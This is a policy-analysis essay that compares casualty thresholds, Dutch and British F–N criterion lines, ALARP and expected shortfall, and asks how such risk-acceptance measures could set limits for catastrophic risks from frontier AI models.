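A casualty threshold does little on its own, as New York's RAISE Act illustrates. The act originally defined "critical harm" as 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), it also prohibited large developers from deploying a model that would create an "unreasonable risk" of such harm. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Hochul signed amendments on March 27, 2026, which take effect in January 2027. The amended text from the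 New York State Senate lowers the threshold to California's level of more than fifty people, so the law covers smaller disasters, but the legislature also removed the prohibition on deployment.

California had changed its threshold in the same way. According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier draft of its bill set the threshold at more than 100 people.

The table compares these levels with Britain's, with the European code of practice, and with the company definitions that the Future of Life Institute collected.

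| Source of the level | Casualty level | How likely is too likely? |
|---|---|---|
| HSE, 2001 | 50 or more killed | More than 1 in 5,000 per year |
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | "Foreseeable and material risk" |
| New York, original RAISE Act | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | "Unreasonable risk" |
| New York, amended RAISE Act | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | "Foreseeable and material risk" |
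| EU code of practice | None prescribed | Companies set their own measurable tiers |
| Anthropic | More than 50 killed (an example) | No figure |
| xAI | More than 100 killed | "Foreseeable and non-trivial risk" |
| OpenAI | Thousands killed or gravely injured | No figure |

Only HSE states a probability. Without one, a casualty level defines the scope of a rule but sets no limit. For example, one AI model might have a 1 in 10 chance per year of causing an incident that kills 60 people, and another a 1 in 10 million chance. The first risk is 500 times HSE's limit, and the second is 1/2,000 of it. Both incidents meet the American definitions, so the models' treatment depends on whether the risk is "material". A company or a court would presumably call the first risk material and the second not, but the statute doesn't specify where between them a risk becomes material.

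The company policies have the same gap. Stelling and colleagues found that thresholds often use words like "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Several companies also measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards weaken across the industry.

Navaie gives the best reason for leaving the number out. Aircraft designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, but they have accident records and well-defined ways an aircraft can fail. AI safety researchers have neither, and the systems keep changing. Navaie therefore takes from aviation only the principle that more serious potential failures require stronger evidence. Navaie seems right not to adopt aviation's figure, which nobody could verify for an AI model, but that doesn't rule out a cruder number. The difference between 1 in 10 and 1 in 10 million is large enough for even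 bad estimates to be useful.

### Events far beyond the level

The main objection to the measure is that it does not depend on how far an event exceeds the casualty level. Suppose the limit is a 0.1% chance per year of an event with more than 100,000 deaths, and consider three imaginary AI models.

| Model | Yearly probability | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths per year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
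| A | 0.09% | 150,000 | 135 | Pass |
| B | 0.09% | 1 billion | 900,000 | Pass |
| C | 0.11% | 150,000 | 165 | Fail |

Model B passes and model C fails, although B's expected deaths are more than 5,000 times C's. Changing the tail index raised expected deaths from 600 to 170,000 but left the exceedance probability at 0.3%. That stability is an advantage for a regulator who can't estimate the tail, but a regulator who learned that the tail was fat would have no way to act on that knowledge under this limit.

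The limit could also distort spending on safety. A company would get no credit for a vaccine stockpile that held an epidemic to 200,000 deaths instead of a billion, because both tolls are above the threshold, while a precaution that cut the toll from 110,000 to 90,000 would mean the risk no longer counted at all. Expected shortfall, the average toll among the worst outcomes, is one way to measure how severe outcomes above the threshold would be.

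Lowering the casualty level doesn't help, because the probability then mostly reflects smaller, more frequent events. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports forecasts for two very different levels, collected in May and June. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert's probability that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2050 that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years was 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid.

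Spread evenly over the forecast period, a 62% probability is about 4% per year, or 200 times the British limit for 50 deaths at one industrial site. The comparison is rough because the forecast covers all AI everywhere. The forecasters were mostly thinking of errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks. If a government limited only the probability of 50 deaths, companies would concentrate on preventing these events, because even a large cut in the risk of a global catastrophe would barely change that probability.

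The alternative threshold of $100 billion in damage makes the forecast even harder to interpret. At the $8.75 million per life that Righetti used, that much damage is equivalent to about 11,000 deaths, far more than the forecast's threshold of 50. In *Prioritizing risks from AI*, the death threshold is the higher of the two. Experts judged the chance of an outcome with more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, and a million deaths is equivalent to almost $9 trillion at the same value per life. The epidemic survey's thresholds of 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion match much better.

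Supporters of exceedance probabilities can reply that a regulator could set limits at several death tolls instead of one. It could allow a 0.1% chance per year of more than 100,000 deaths, 0.01% for more than a million, and so on up to 0.00001% for a billion or more. Models A and C would get the same results as before, but model B's probability would now be 9,000 times the limit at the top level. Because the five levels rise by factors of ten and the world has only about eight billion people, no event could kill more than ten times as many people as the highest level it reaches.

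This answers most of the objection, but it weakens the original case. A single level was appealing partly because nobody had to guess about the very worst events, whereas with several levels forecasters have to estimate the probability of a billion deaths. They may find that easier than estimating an average, since they can take each level separately. But they have no past cases for the top levels, and a limit of 1 in 10 million per year is far below the probabilities at which anyone has shown forecasters to be reliable.

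The regulator also has to decide how quickly the tolerated probability should fall from one level to the next. In the example, it falls tenfold for each tenfold increase in deaths, giving a criterion line with a slope of 1. Regulators who think large accidents deserve extra weight make it fall faster.

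## The case for criterion lines that weigh large accidents more heavily

The Dutch line for industrial sites is F = 0.001/N², which has a slope of 2. Under it, a site may have an accident that kills ten or more people at most once in 100,000 years, 100 or more once in 10 million years, and 1,000 or more once in a billion years.

A site must meet the limit at every N, so it can't use its whole allowance of expected deaths on one rare disaster. The line also weighs larger accidents more heavily, allowing one that kills 60,000 people only a millionth as often as one that kills 60.

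Raising the constant C, here 0.001, by a factor of ten lets accidents of every size happen ten times as often. Raising the slope from 1 to 2 leaves the limit unchanged at one death but makes it ten times stricter at ten deaths and 1,000 times stricter at 1,000.

A regulator can also cut the line off at a maximum death toll, which rules out any larger accident, however unlikely. A cut-off at a minimum probability is more lenient, because the line runs flat once it has fallen to, say, 1 in a billion. The same limit then applies to an accident that could kill a million people as to one that could kill 1,000.

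### How the Dutch arrived at their line

The Dutch have regulated the siting of dangerous industry since a ship carrying gunpowder exploded in Leiden in 1807 and killed over 150 people. *How safe is safe enough?* (Jongejan, 2008), a doctoral thesis on Dutch safety policy, recounts that the country's ruler at the time, Louis Napoleon, responded with a decree on where hazardous establishments could stand.

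Probabilities came into it much later. *Introduction of the concept of risk within safety science in The Netherlands* describes the public debate in 1975 over whether to let tankers of liquefied natural gas into Rotterdam harbour. People feared that gas clouds could explode with the force of an atomic bomb, and officials wanted numbers to set against those fears. Explosions at chemical plants in Flixborough, England, and Beek, the Netherlands, had also just done far more damage than experts had expected.

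A study of six hazardous installations near Rotterdam followed. *Better science does not make decisions easier* (Ale, 2014), a memoir of forty years in Dutch risk analysis, reports that the calculated potential for disaster was high even compared with the country's flood risk. Industry disliked the findings, and the results on the danger to groups stayed secret for about five years.

In 1978 the research organisation TNO began a national study of liquefied petroleum gas (LPG), which Dutch drivers used as a motor fuel. TNO calculated the expected number of deaths, the chance that a person at a given place would be killed, and the chance that an accident would kill a given number of people. The Dutch government's 2004 decree on industrial safety based its criteria on the last two and left out expected deaths, the measure British inspectors came to prefer.

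Analysts at first plotted each accident scenario as a separate point, with its own frequency and death toll, but Ale recalls that the picture depended heavily on how they divided accidents into scenarios. Suppose a tank has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of an explosion that kills about 100 people. An analyst who splits this into ten wind directions gets ten points at 1 in 10,000, and the tank looks ten times safer. An F–N curve adds the ten frequencies back together, because it plots the total frequency of accidents that kill N or more people.

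Ale credits the curve to F. R. Farmer, who in 1967 proposed a risk criterion for the safety and siting of nuclear reactors. Ale writes that "governments do not like to be inventors," and the Dutch adopted the curve partly because it already existed.

*Premises for Risk Management*, a policy paper that the Dutch government presented to parliament in 1989, laid the foundations of the modern system. The government first drew the criterion line for LPG filling stations. Jongejan reports that it originally decided how strict to be by weighing the benefits of lower risk against the costs, which fell mainly on the state. It later applied the same line to every site, including refineries, covered by the Seveso directive, the European law on major industrial accidents. An attempt to extend the line to airports failed.

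A former senior official told Jongejan that the criterion was uniform because politicians thought they couldn't adopt a more lenient one than that for filling stations. The limit for a refinery therefore reflects a balance of costs and benefits at filling stations, which are much smaller. Britain's 50-death criterion has a similar weakness because it generalises from Canvey Island.

The Dutch criterion line for group risk was not legally binding, according to Jongejan. An authority could let a site exceed the line if it justified the decision, and TU Delft adds that it also had to justify accepting a risk below the line. The 2004 decree did give legal force to a limit on individual risk. The chance that someone who stayed permanently at a house, school or hospital would die in an accident could not exceed 1 in a million per year, and authorities had to refuse permits that would break this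 limit.

Before the Environment and Planning Act took effect in 2024, authorities often faced a stricter test in practice than the line itself, because a "stand-still" principle required them to give reasons for any increase in the risk to groups.

### How much stricter than Britain?

The table compares the Dutch line with a slope-1 line through Britain's criterion of 50 deaths at 1 in 5,000 per year.

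| Deaths (N or more) | Dutch line | British point, slope 1 | How much stricter the Dutch line is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 10 times |
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 times |
| 50 | 1 in 2.5 million | 1 in 5,000 | 500 times |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 times |
| 1 million | 1 in a million billion | 1 in 100 million | 10 million times |

The two countries differ only tenfold over an accident with one death. The slope accounts for the rest of the gap.

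The British and Dutch lines have different roles, since the British line marks the point where a risk becomes intolerable. The Dutch line may be better compared with HSE's "broadly acceptable" boundary, which is a hundred times lower and meets the Dutch line at ten deaths. For larger accidents, the Dutch line is still stricter. A 1 in 50 million chance of killing 1,000 people falls below HSE's boundary but is 20 times the Dutch limit.

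### Lines in other countries

The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* compares how seven EU member states, then including Britain, handled land near hazardous sites. It found criterion lines only in the Netherlands and in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. Both lines have a slope of 2, but the Flemish line allows accidents of each size ten times as often as the Dutch one.

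France used a grid instead, with classes of frequency and severity that each differ by a factor of ten. Along the edge of the green region, which marks the lowest risk, frequency drops two classes for each step up in severity, a slope of 2. Along the edge of the red region, the slope is 1 until the last step, from "catastrophic" to "disastrous" accidents, where it is 2. Germany ignored frequencies and based safety distances on reference accidents, which did not include the worst ones.

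In its summary, the Danish Environmental Protection Agency (2009) describes European practice as converging on a limit of 1 in 1,000 per year for one death, falling by a factor of 100 when the consequences are ten times larger. This is the Dutch line, and the evidence for a consensus around it is rather thin, consisting of two neighbours whose limits differ tenfold and part of a French grid.

Practice also varies across industries. Spouge and Skjong (2015), in *Risk Acceptance Criteria and Risk Based Damage Stability*, compared passenger shipping with seven other fields, from aviation to healthcare, and found more differences than similarities. They suggest that shipping regulators might follow the chemical industry and treat F–N lines as guidelines that encourage companies to prevent catastrophes, rather than as rigid rules.

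### Why should the slope be 2?

The usual reason for a steep slope is the public's scale aversion, but other arguments don't depend on public opinion.

Ale's argument comes from utility theory. If harm grows faster than the number of deaths, the probability of an accident has to fall faster than the number of deaths rises, or large accidents will have a higher expected harm than small ones. A slope of 2 fits harm that grows with the square of the death toll, so an accident that kills ten people does as much harm as 100 accidents that each kill one.

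Jongejan points out that a large accident affects people who live nowhere near it. If a filling station explodes, people all over the country may start to worry about their own. If the station's owner and neighbours agreed on the level of risk between themselves, they would have no reason to consider those people, so they would accept too high a chance of disaster. This is a good reason for a government to intervene, but it doesn't show how fast the tolerated frequency should fall as the number of deaths rises.

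The Danish agency gives two more reasons. A major accident can overwhelm the emergency services, so that more of the injured die. It can also hit one neighbourhood or workforce so hard that the group cannot cope with its losses.

The point about emergency services is weak, because a good risk model already includes the extra deaths in N, and using a steeper line counts them twice. The point about communities is stronger, since a village that loses a third of its people suffers harm that the death toll doesn't measure.

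The agency concedes that no specific argument supports a slope of exactly 2, since nobody can quantify these effects. It suggests that the slope could be 1 for accidents with up to about three to five deaths, which emergency services can handle, and steeper than 2 for those with more than 500 to 1,000.

A slope of 2 is also hard to believe as a statement of values. The Dutch line allows an accident that kills 1,000 people a millionth as often as one that kills a single person, as if the large accident were as bad as a million separate deaths. Jongejan doubts that anyone can easily derive such lines from expected utility theory, and treats them as practical tools for roughly balancing risk against other interests. Treating them this way avoids the absurd conclusion but gives up Ale's argument for the slope.

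The Dutch government did not apply the principle consistently either. Floods can kill far more people than accidents at filling stations, but Jongejan notes that the government's cost-benefit analyses for flood defences gave each death the same value, however many people a flood might kill.

Even without scale aversion, a steep line has the advantage of limiting expected deaths without requiring the regulator to guess the size of the largest accident. If a site's curve ran exactly along the Dutch line, which has a slope of 2, the site would cause about 0.0016 expected deaths per year, whether its largest possible accident killed 1,000 people or eight billion. Along the British line, which has a slope of 1, raising that maximum from 1,000 to eight billion would triple expected deaths. Any slope above 1 eventually limits expected deaths in this way, so this is not an argument for a slope of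 2 in particular.

### A slope of 2 from the standard deviation

The closest thing to a derivation of such criterion lines comes from the Dutch technical advisory committee on flood defences. Its report, *Some considerations of an acceptable level of risk in the Netherlands* (Vrijling, 1985), used accident statistics to infer the accident probability that society apparently accepts. Jongejan calls such inference controversial because it assumes that the risks people live with are the ones they ought to live with.

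The committee's rule, as TU Delft presents it, limits the risk from an activity across the whole country:

E(N) + kσ(N) ≤ 100β

Here E(N) is the expected number of deaths per year, and σ(N) is the standard deviation of that number. The committee proposed setting k, the weight on the standard deviation, to 3. The policy factor β is higher for activities that people choose and benefit from. It is 100 for mountaineering, 1 for driving a car, and 0.01 for living near a factory.

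Two hazards show what the standard deviation adds. One has a 1 in 100 chance per year of killing one person, and the other a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 100. Both cause 0.01 expected deaths per year. For an accident with probability p that kills N people, the variance σ² is p(1−p)N², so the standard deviations are about 0.1 and 1. With k at 3, the left side of the rule comes to about 0.31 for the small accident and 3.01 for the large one. (TU Delft's formula has N where it should have N². In one version of the textbook, both standard deviations come out at about 0.1, and the difference that the example should illustrate disappears.)

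The rule leads to a criterion line for a single site in four steps.

1. **Take one site.** An accident there has a small yearly probability p and kills N people. Expected deaths are pN, and the variance is approximately pN².
2. **Add up the country.** With M independent sites of this kind, expected deaths are MpN. The variances also add, so the standard deviation is N√(Mp).
3. **Drop the smaller term.** For rare, large accidents, expected deaths are tiny compared with k times the standard deviation. The rule becomes kN√(Mp) ≤ 100β.
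4. **Solve for p.** The result is p ≤ C/N², where C = (100β/(k√M))².

With β = 0.03, k = 3 and 1,000 sites, C is (3/94.9)², or 0.001, which gives the Dutch line. To check this, suppose that each of the 1,000 sites has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of an accident that kills ten people. Expected deaths are 0.1 per year and the standard deviation is 1, so the left side of the rule is 0.1 + 3 × 1 = 3.1. This is slightly over the limit of 3 because step 3 left out the expected deaths.

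The slope of 2 comes entirely from using the standard deviation, since the variance grows with the square of the death toll. TU Delft calls k the risk aversion index, but raising it from 3 to 5 would lower the line without making it steeper. The argument therefore supports a slope of 2 only if there is a reason to measure risk by the standard deviation.

The argument for the line's height is even less convincing. The committee's own policy factor for a factory is 0.01, not 0.03, which would make C nine times smaller. Jongejan traces the line's strictness to a weighing of costs and benefits, so the formula looks like a later justification for the line rather than its source. C also depends on how many sites share the national limit. For 100 flood-prone areas and a β of 0.1, TU Delft gets a line of 0.11/N², about 110 times more lenient than the line for a chemical site.

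The derivation also assumes that each site can have only one size of accident. If each of 1,000 sites could have accidents of every size up to 1,000 deaths, at exactly the frequencies the Dutch line allows, the left side of the national rule would be about 12.6, or four times the limit.

### Steep lines and pandemics

The Danish agency thought that changing the slope for very large accidents would make little difference to ordinary sites, because their curves usually cross the line somewhere in the middle. But a fat-tailed hazard can exceed the line by a growing factor as the death toll rises. If a hazard with a tail index of 0.5 just touches the Dutch line at 1,000 deaths, its frequency is about 32,000 times the limit at a million deaths and a billion times the limit at a billion deaths. The strictest test for such a hazard is always at the largest death toll the modeller allows, so a line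 meant to limit events of every size in effect limits only the largest.

The tolerated probabilities also become too small to be practical. Righetti put the yearly chance of a deliberate epidemic without AI at 0.15%, with an average of 2.5 million deaths. The Dutch line allows an event that kills 2.5 million people about once in six million billion years, and Righetti's estimate is about nine trillion times that frequency. A regulator would presumably choose a larger C for a global technology than for a filling station, but treating the whole activity as one site in the committee's formula, with β still at 0.03, raises C only to 1, which leaves the estimate nine billion times too high. An AI model would fail the criterion if it raised the chance of such an epidemic by any amount a forecaster could detect.

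Dutch analysts faced a mild form of this problem with chemical sites. According to the Danish Environmental Protection Agency, their handbook used a lower limit of 1 in 100 million per year for the scenarios that determine how far an accident could reach. A scenario that killed 1,000 people and had a frequency of 1 in 200 million per year would be five times as frequent as the criterion line allows, but the handbook's limit would exclude it.

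An AI regulator could similarly flatten the line at the lowest probability that forecasters can estimate with any confidence. If that were 1 in 10,000 per year, a line of 1/N² would flatten at 100 deaths. Above that point, the regulator would be applying an ordinary limit on exceedance probability.

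## The case for using several measures together

Some engineers and regulators think that no single measure should settle whether a risk is tolerable, because each leaves out something people have good reason to care about. TU Delft gives the example of a car with a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of killing someone through a technical fault, which a buyer might well accept. If 1,000 people own the car, these faults kill about one person per century, but if ten million own it, they kill about 100 people per year. The risk from each car is the same in both cases, so a limit on individual risk would allow both or neither.

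An average can also hide much higher risks to some people. In the late 1990s the yearly risk of death from gas, averaged over everyone in Great Britain, was about 1 in 1.5 million. HSE usually treats anything below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. It still enforced the gas rules firmly, because some landlords were skipping simple safety checks and their tenants faced much more than the average risk.

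### The strictest of three limits

Dutch engineers developed a method for flood defences that sets three limits and applies whichever is strictest. Each limit gives a permitted yearly probability of flooding for a *dike ring*, an area protected by dikes and high ground. TU Delft works through a simplified example.

**Individual risk.** In 2014 the Dutch government proposed that nobody's chance of dying in a flood should exceed 1 in 100,000 per year. On a cautious estimate, a flood kills a tenth of the people in the ring, so the permitted flood probability is 10^-5 / 0.1 = 10^-4, or 1 in 10,000 per year, however many people live there.

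The flood committee's rule for societal risk, which includes a standard deviation, gives a criterion line of 0.11/n², where n is the number of people a flood would kill.

**Economic optimisation.** Higher dikes cost more but reduce expected damage. Suppose that raising a dike by a metre costs I, that every extra B metres makes a flood about 2.7 times less likely, and that a flood does damage D. With a discount rate of r, the total cost is lowest when the flood probability is I × B × r / D. TU Delft's illustrative values are €5 million for I, 0.33 for B, 2.5% for r, and €50 million of economic damage for each death. The permitted probability of a flood that kills n people is then about 0.0008/n.

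| Deaths in a flood | Individual limit | Economic limit | Societal limit | Strictest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 225 | Individual |
| 50 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 61,000 | 1 in 22,500 | Economic |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1.2 million | 1 in 9 million | Societal |

The individual limit is the strictest up to about eight deaths, the economic limit from there to about 135, and the societal limit above that. The societal limit falls below the individual limit at about 33 deaths, since 0.11/33² is roughly 1 in 10,000, but the economic limit is already lower than both at that point. If a flood kills a tenth of the residents, 135 deaths means a population of about 1,350, so the societal limit would govern any ring with a fair-sized town in it.

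The economic limit differs from the others in the group because reducing risk beyond it costs more than the damage this prevents. At 1,000 deaths, the strictest-of-three method requires a flood probability about seven times lower than the economic optimum. Counting a few million euros more for each death would barely narrow that gap, because the example already counts €50 million of damage per death. The case for the extra spending depends on whether very large disasters deserve extra weight.

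According to TU Delft, the flood standards that the Dutch government proposed in 2014 were based on the principles of this approach. Since 2017, Dutch standards have set a tolerable probability of failure for each of the country's main flood defences.

### A hard limit with cost-benefit analysis below it

Britain uses several measures, each for a different job. HSE's 2001 policy document describes three kinds of criteria that safety regulators use, and a problem with each. Equity-based criteria set a maximum risk for everyone, but regulators who apply them often plan for unrealistic worst cases. Utility-based criteria compare costs with benefits, but put no upper limit on risk. Technology-based criteria require the best available equipment, which could force furniture makers to keep their workshops as clean as medicine factories.

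HSE combines them by dividing risk into three bands.

- **Unacceptable.** An activity in this band has to stop or become safer, whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it. For members of the public the band starts at an individual risk of 1 in 10,000 per year. For large accidents, HSE uses its limit of 1 in 5,000 per year for 50 or more deaths.
- **Tolerable.** The activity may continue if the operator has reduced the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).
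- **Broadly acceptable.** HSE doesn't usually require further action. For individuals this band starts at 1 in a million per year.

An exceedance probability can therefore mark the top of the tolerable band while expected deaths guide decisions inside it. Suppose a hypothetical plant has a 1 in 4,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 60 people. This risk is over the limit, and a cost-benefit argument will not normally justify it. If the operator reduces the chance to 1 in 10,000, the plant is within the limit, but the operator still has to consider a further measure that would halve the chance again. Over 25 years, that measure would prevent 0.075 expected deaths, worth about £124,000 at the 2008 value of £1.65 million per death. Since HSE's cut-off ratio of cost to benefit ran from 1 to about 10, the operator might have to spend anything from £124,000 to £1.2 million on it.

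Precautions that make no difference to the hard limit also count in the middle band. An emergency shelter that cut the death toll from 60 to 52 would leave the probability of 50 or more deaths unchanged but reduce expected deaths by 13%.

HSE's document on nuclear power stations described the same approach as setting a level of risk that is just tolerable and then telling each employer to do better. Employers must meet the basic standard even if it puts them out of business, and they may argue about expense only after they have met it.

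How much better they must do is less clear. HSE acknowledged in its withdrawn guidance for chemical sites that nobody had settled how the cut-off ratio should rise between its two ends. In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), UK ministers argued that the nuclear industry had become too cautious. They cited a target of 0.02 millisieverts of radiation per year for the public, when the average person in Britain receives 2.6 from all sources. They planned to define "grossly disproportionate" in law by the end of 2026 but to leave the three bands alone. HSE, which has been reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors, likewise said in 2025 that it did not intend to change the framework's principles.

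### Expected shortfall

The British scheme has a gap if its only hard limit is an exceedance probability. The imaginary AI model B, with its 0.09% chance per year of killing a billion people, would fall in the tolerable band. Because the model would cause 900,000 expected deaths per year, its developer would have to buy almost any safeguard available. But if no safeguard worked, the developer could still release the model.

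Banks had a similar problem with *value-at-risk*, the loss that a bank should exceed only in some small share of cases, such as 1%. Two banks can have the same value-at-risk even if one would lose slightly more than that in those rare cases and the other would go bankrupt. Because value-at-risk doesn't reflect how bad the losses beyond the cut-off are, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes international standards for banks, decided in 2016 to replace it with *expected shortfall* in its capital rules for trading losses.

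Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst q% of cases. Written out for deaths per year, with q as a fraction, it is

ES_q = (1/q) × ∫ VaR_u du, with u running from 0 to q,

where VaR_u is the death toll that only a fraction u of years exceed. The integral adds up the tolls in the worst years, and dividing by q turns the total into an average.

Suppose that nobody dies in 98% of years, 100,000 people die in 1.9% of years, and ten million die in 0.1%. The worst 1% of years consists of the 0.1% with ten million deaths and another 0.9% with 100,000. Expected shortfall is the average over that worst 1%, which is 0.1 × 10,000,000 + 0.9 × 100,000, or 1.09 million deaths. Value-at-risk at the same level is 100,000. If the worst disaster killed a billion people instead of ten million, expected shortfall would rise to about 100 million, but value-at-risk would stay at 100,000.

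Unlike an exceedance limit, expected shortfall reflects how far deaths exceed the threshold. Model A has a 0.09% annual chance of 150,000 deaths, and model B has the same chance of 1 billion. Expected shortfall, the average death toll in the worst 0.1% of years, is 135,000 for model A and 900 million for model B.

However, those figures are the models' expected deaths, 135 and 900,000 per year, divided by 0.001. This happens whenever the yearly chance of any deaths is below q%, because the worst q% of years then include every death. Banks don't have this problem because they lose money on many ordinary days. For a rare catastrophe, limiting expected shortfall is therefore equivalent to limiting expected deaths, unless the regulator picks a very small q.

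A regulator could avoid this by averaging only over events above the casualty level, but then preventing some disasters can raise the average. If nine possible epidemics would each kill 100,000 people and an equally likely tenth would kill ten million, the average is 1.09 million. A company that prevented the nine smaller epidemics would raise its average to ten million.

Like expected deaths, expected shortfall depends heavily on the tail index, and it can be infinite if losses are not capped. The Basel Committee kept value-at-risk for checking banks' models against their actual results, partly because counting the days on which losses exceed a fixed figure is simpler than checking an average of rare losses.

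### What a combined rule for AI could look like

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how an AI regulator could use two thresholds, as British regulators do, with ALARP or another test for risks that fall between them. The paper doesn't propose numbers, so the ones below are only illustrative. They also cover model C, which had a 0.11% chance of 150,000 deaths.

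| Model | Chance of more than 100,000 deaths (limit 0.1%) | Expected shortfall, worst 0.1% of years (limit 1 million deaths) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.09% | 135,000 | Within both limits, so ALARP applies |
| B | 0.09% | 900 million | Over the limit on shortfall |
| C | 0.11% | 150,000 | Over the limit on probability |

A safeguard that halved Model A's risk would prevent about 68 expected deaths per year, worth $590 million at the $8.75 million per life that Righetti used. Because the model is close to a hard limit, a British-style cost-to-benefit ratio of 10 would still require its developer to spend up to $5.9 billion a year on that safeguard if nothing cheaper worked as well.

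A limit on individual risk would add little, because a risk that is small for each person can be very large for the world, as with TU Delft's car. HSE's maximum for the public, 1 in 10,000 per year, would allow 800,000 deaths per year if it applied to eight billion people. Righetti's estimate of 14,000 expected deaths with AI is less than 2 in a million per person.

The middle band is harder to transfer to AI. Ziosi and colleagues warn that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to very uncertain, safety-critical decisions and to harms that nobody can quantify, and AI involves both. However, *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for frontier AI, suggests that ALARP could ease the problem that even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe would make the severity of the harm appear infinite. Under ALARP, a developer could deploy a system once further precautions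 became grossly disproportionate.

But ALARP doesn't help if the harm is infinite, because no cost is then disproportionate to reducing the risk. The developer first has to give the catastrophe a finite value, and even a modest one leads to heavy spending. If extinction counts only as eight billion deaths, cutting its probability by one in a billion prevents eight expected deaths, worth £13 million at HSE's 2008 figure for preventing a death. This is probably a reason to want a hard limit above the ALARP band, so that the decision doesn't rest entirely on such calculations.

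Koessler and colleagues would make the limit somewhat less binding until risk estimates improve. Until then, a company that crossed it might have to notify its board or a regulator, which could have the power to veto the release.

### Choosing the convenient measure

The more measures there are, the easier it is for a company to find one that its model passes. The developer of model B could cite its low probability, and the developer of model C its modest expected shortfall. A regulator under pressure to approve a model could do the same. Precedents from other industries would give them even more thresholds to choose from. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the unacceptable frequency for 1,000 deaths is 1 in 10,000 per year for transporting dangerous substances in Britain, but 1 in a billion per year for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland.

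The Dutch method removes this choice. If the strictest limit always binds, passing one test is no defence against failing another, and models B and C both stay unreleased. The rule also excludes a kind of trade that Ziosi and colleagues report from other fields, in which a developer may accept a greater risk in one place if it has achieved an equal or larger reduction elsewhere. (They leave open whether a single unacceptable risk, say from cyberattacks, should rule out a model whose other risks are fine.)

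The method works for dikes because each limit is the strictest for some realistic size of flood. If an AI regulator included the Dutch industrial line with its slope of 2, that line would be the strictest for practically every pandemic, and the other limits would almost never affect the decision. More tests also mean more false alarms. If three tests each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly failing a safe model, 27% of safe models would fail at least one. The real figure would be lower, because the tests would use the same risk model and share most of its errors.

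A company could still make every measure look better by choosing convenient inputs, such as a thinner tail or fewer attackers. Koessler and colleagues think that setting limits in advance stops companies from deciding afterwards that whatever risk they found is acceptable, but also gives them a stronger incentive to produce low estimates. They suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies split the work among separate assessors. For a biological attack, one assessor might estimate how much AI helps with acquiring a pathogen and another how much it helps with releasing it, so that no assessor produces the final figure alone.

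## Whether many deaths at once are worse than the same number spread out

The slope of a criterion line implies a judgment about how bad large disasters are. Engineers express such judgments as a *disutility*, a number for how bad an event is, and often set it at N^b for an event that kills N people. Every death counts the same if b is 1, but if b is above 1, a death counts for more when other people die in the same event. For a hazard with only one possible death toll, capping expected disutility gives a criterion line with slope b, so the Dutch line corresponds to a b of 2. According to SATW, the Swiss academy of engineering sciences, analysts who allow for aversion to large disasters use values of b from 1.2 to 2.

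| b | Disutility of 1,000 single deaths | Disutility of one event with 1,000 deaths | Weight per death at 1,000 deaths | Weight per death at 100 million deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 1,000 | 3,981 | 4 | 40 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 1 million | 1,000 | 100 million |

Suppose rescuers can save one person from a disaster that would otherwise kill 1,000. If the exponent b is 2, the rescue does as much good as preventing 1,999 separate deaths (1,000² − 999²). If b is 1.2, it does as much good as preventing about five. Someone could sincerely believe the figure of five, but it is hard to imagine anyone acting on the figure of 1,999.

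### Why a large disaster might be worse

The US President and Vice President don't fly together. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) points out that flying separately leaves expected deaths unchanged. It nearly doubles the chance that at least one of them dies but makes losing both far less likely, and the country can replace one leader more easily than two.

A town can also replace a few teachers or firefighters more easily than most of them at once, which adds to the Danish agency's point about communities that cannot cope with their losses.

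For families, though, the same reasoning favors taking the risk together. In 1968 the economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly and can choose among four aircraft, one of which is defective, but they don't know which. If they each take a different plane, one will certainly die and the other three will mourn. If they fly together, they have a 3 in 4 chance of all surviving and a 1 in 4 chance of all dying. The expected number of deaths is one in both cases, and Schelling thought society should encourage them to take the same plane.

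*Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1984) adds that people treat accidents as signals of future trouble. The meltdown at the Three Mile Island reactor in 1979 killed nobody at the time, but it led the United States to tighten its nuclear rules. A train crash that kills 50 people in a familiar way may change very little. This is a reason to consider more than the deaths themselves, but it doesn't support modelling the harm of N deaths as N^b, because the size of the reaction depends on what the accident reveals. The paper concludes that there isn't enough justification for modelling the effect on society with any function of the death toll.

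A different argument applies only to human extinction. If a disaster kills 99% of humanity, the survivors may rebuild, but if it kills everyone, it also prevents the lives of all the people who would have been born later. The philosopher Derek Parfit therefore thought that killing the last 1% would be worse than killing the first 99%.

The American judge Richard Posner put the cost of human extinction in the year 2100 at $336 quadrillion. He multiplied 12 billion people by $28 million each, a value he set high to reflect the horror of the event. Rheinberger and Treich note that others consider even this figure much too low. Under the argument about future generations, Posner's figure is wrong because it counts only the people alive at the time.

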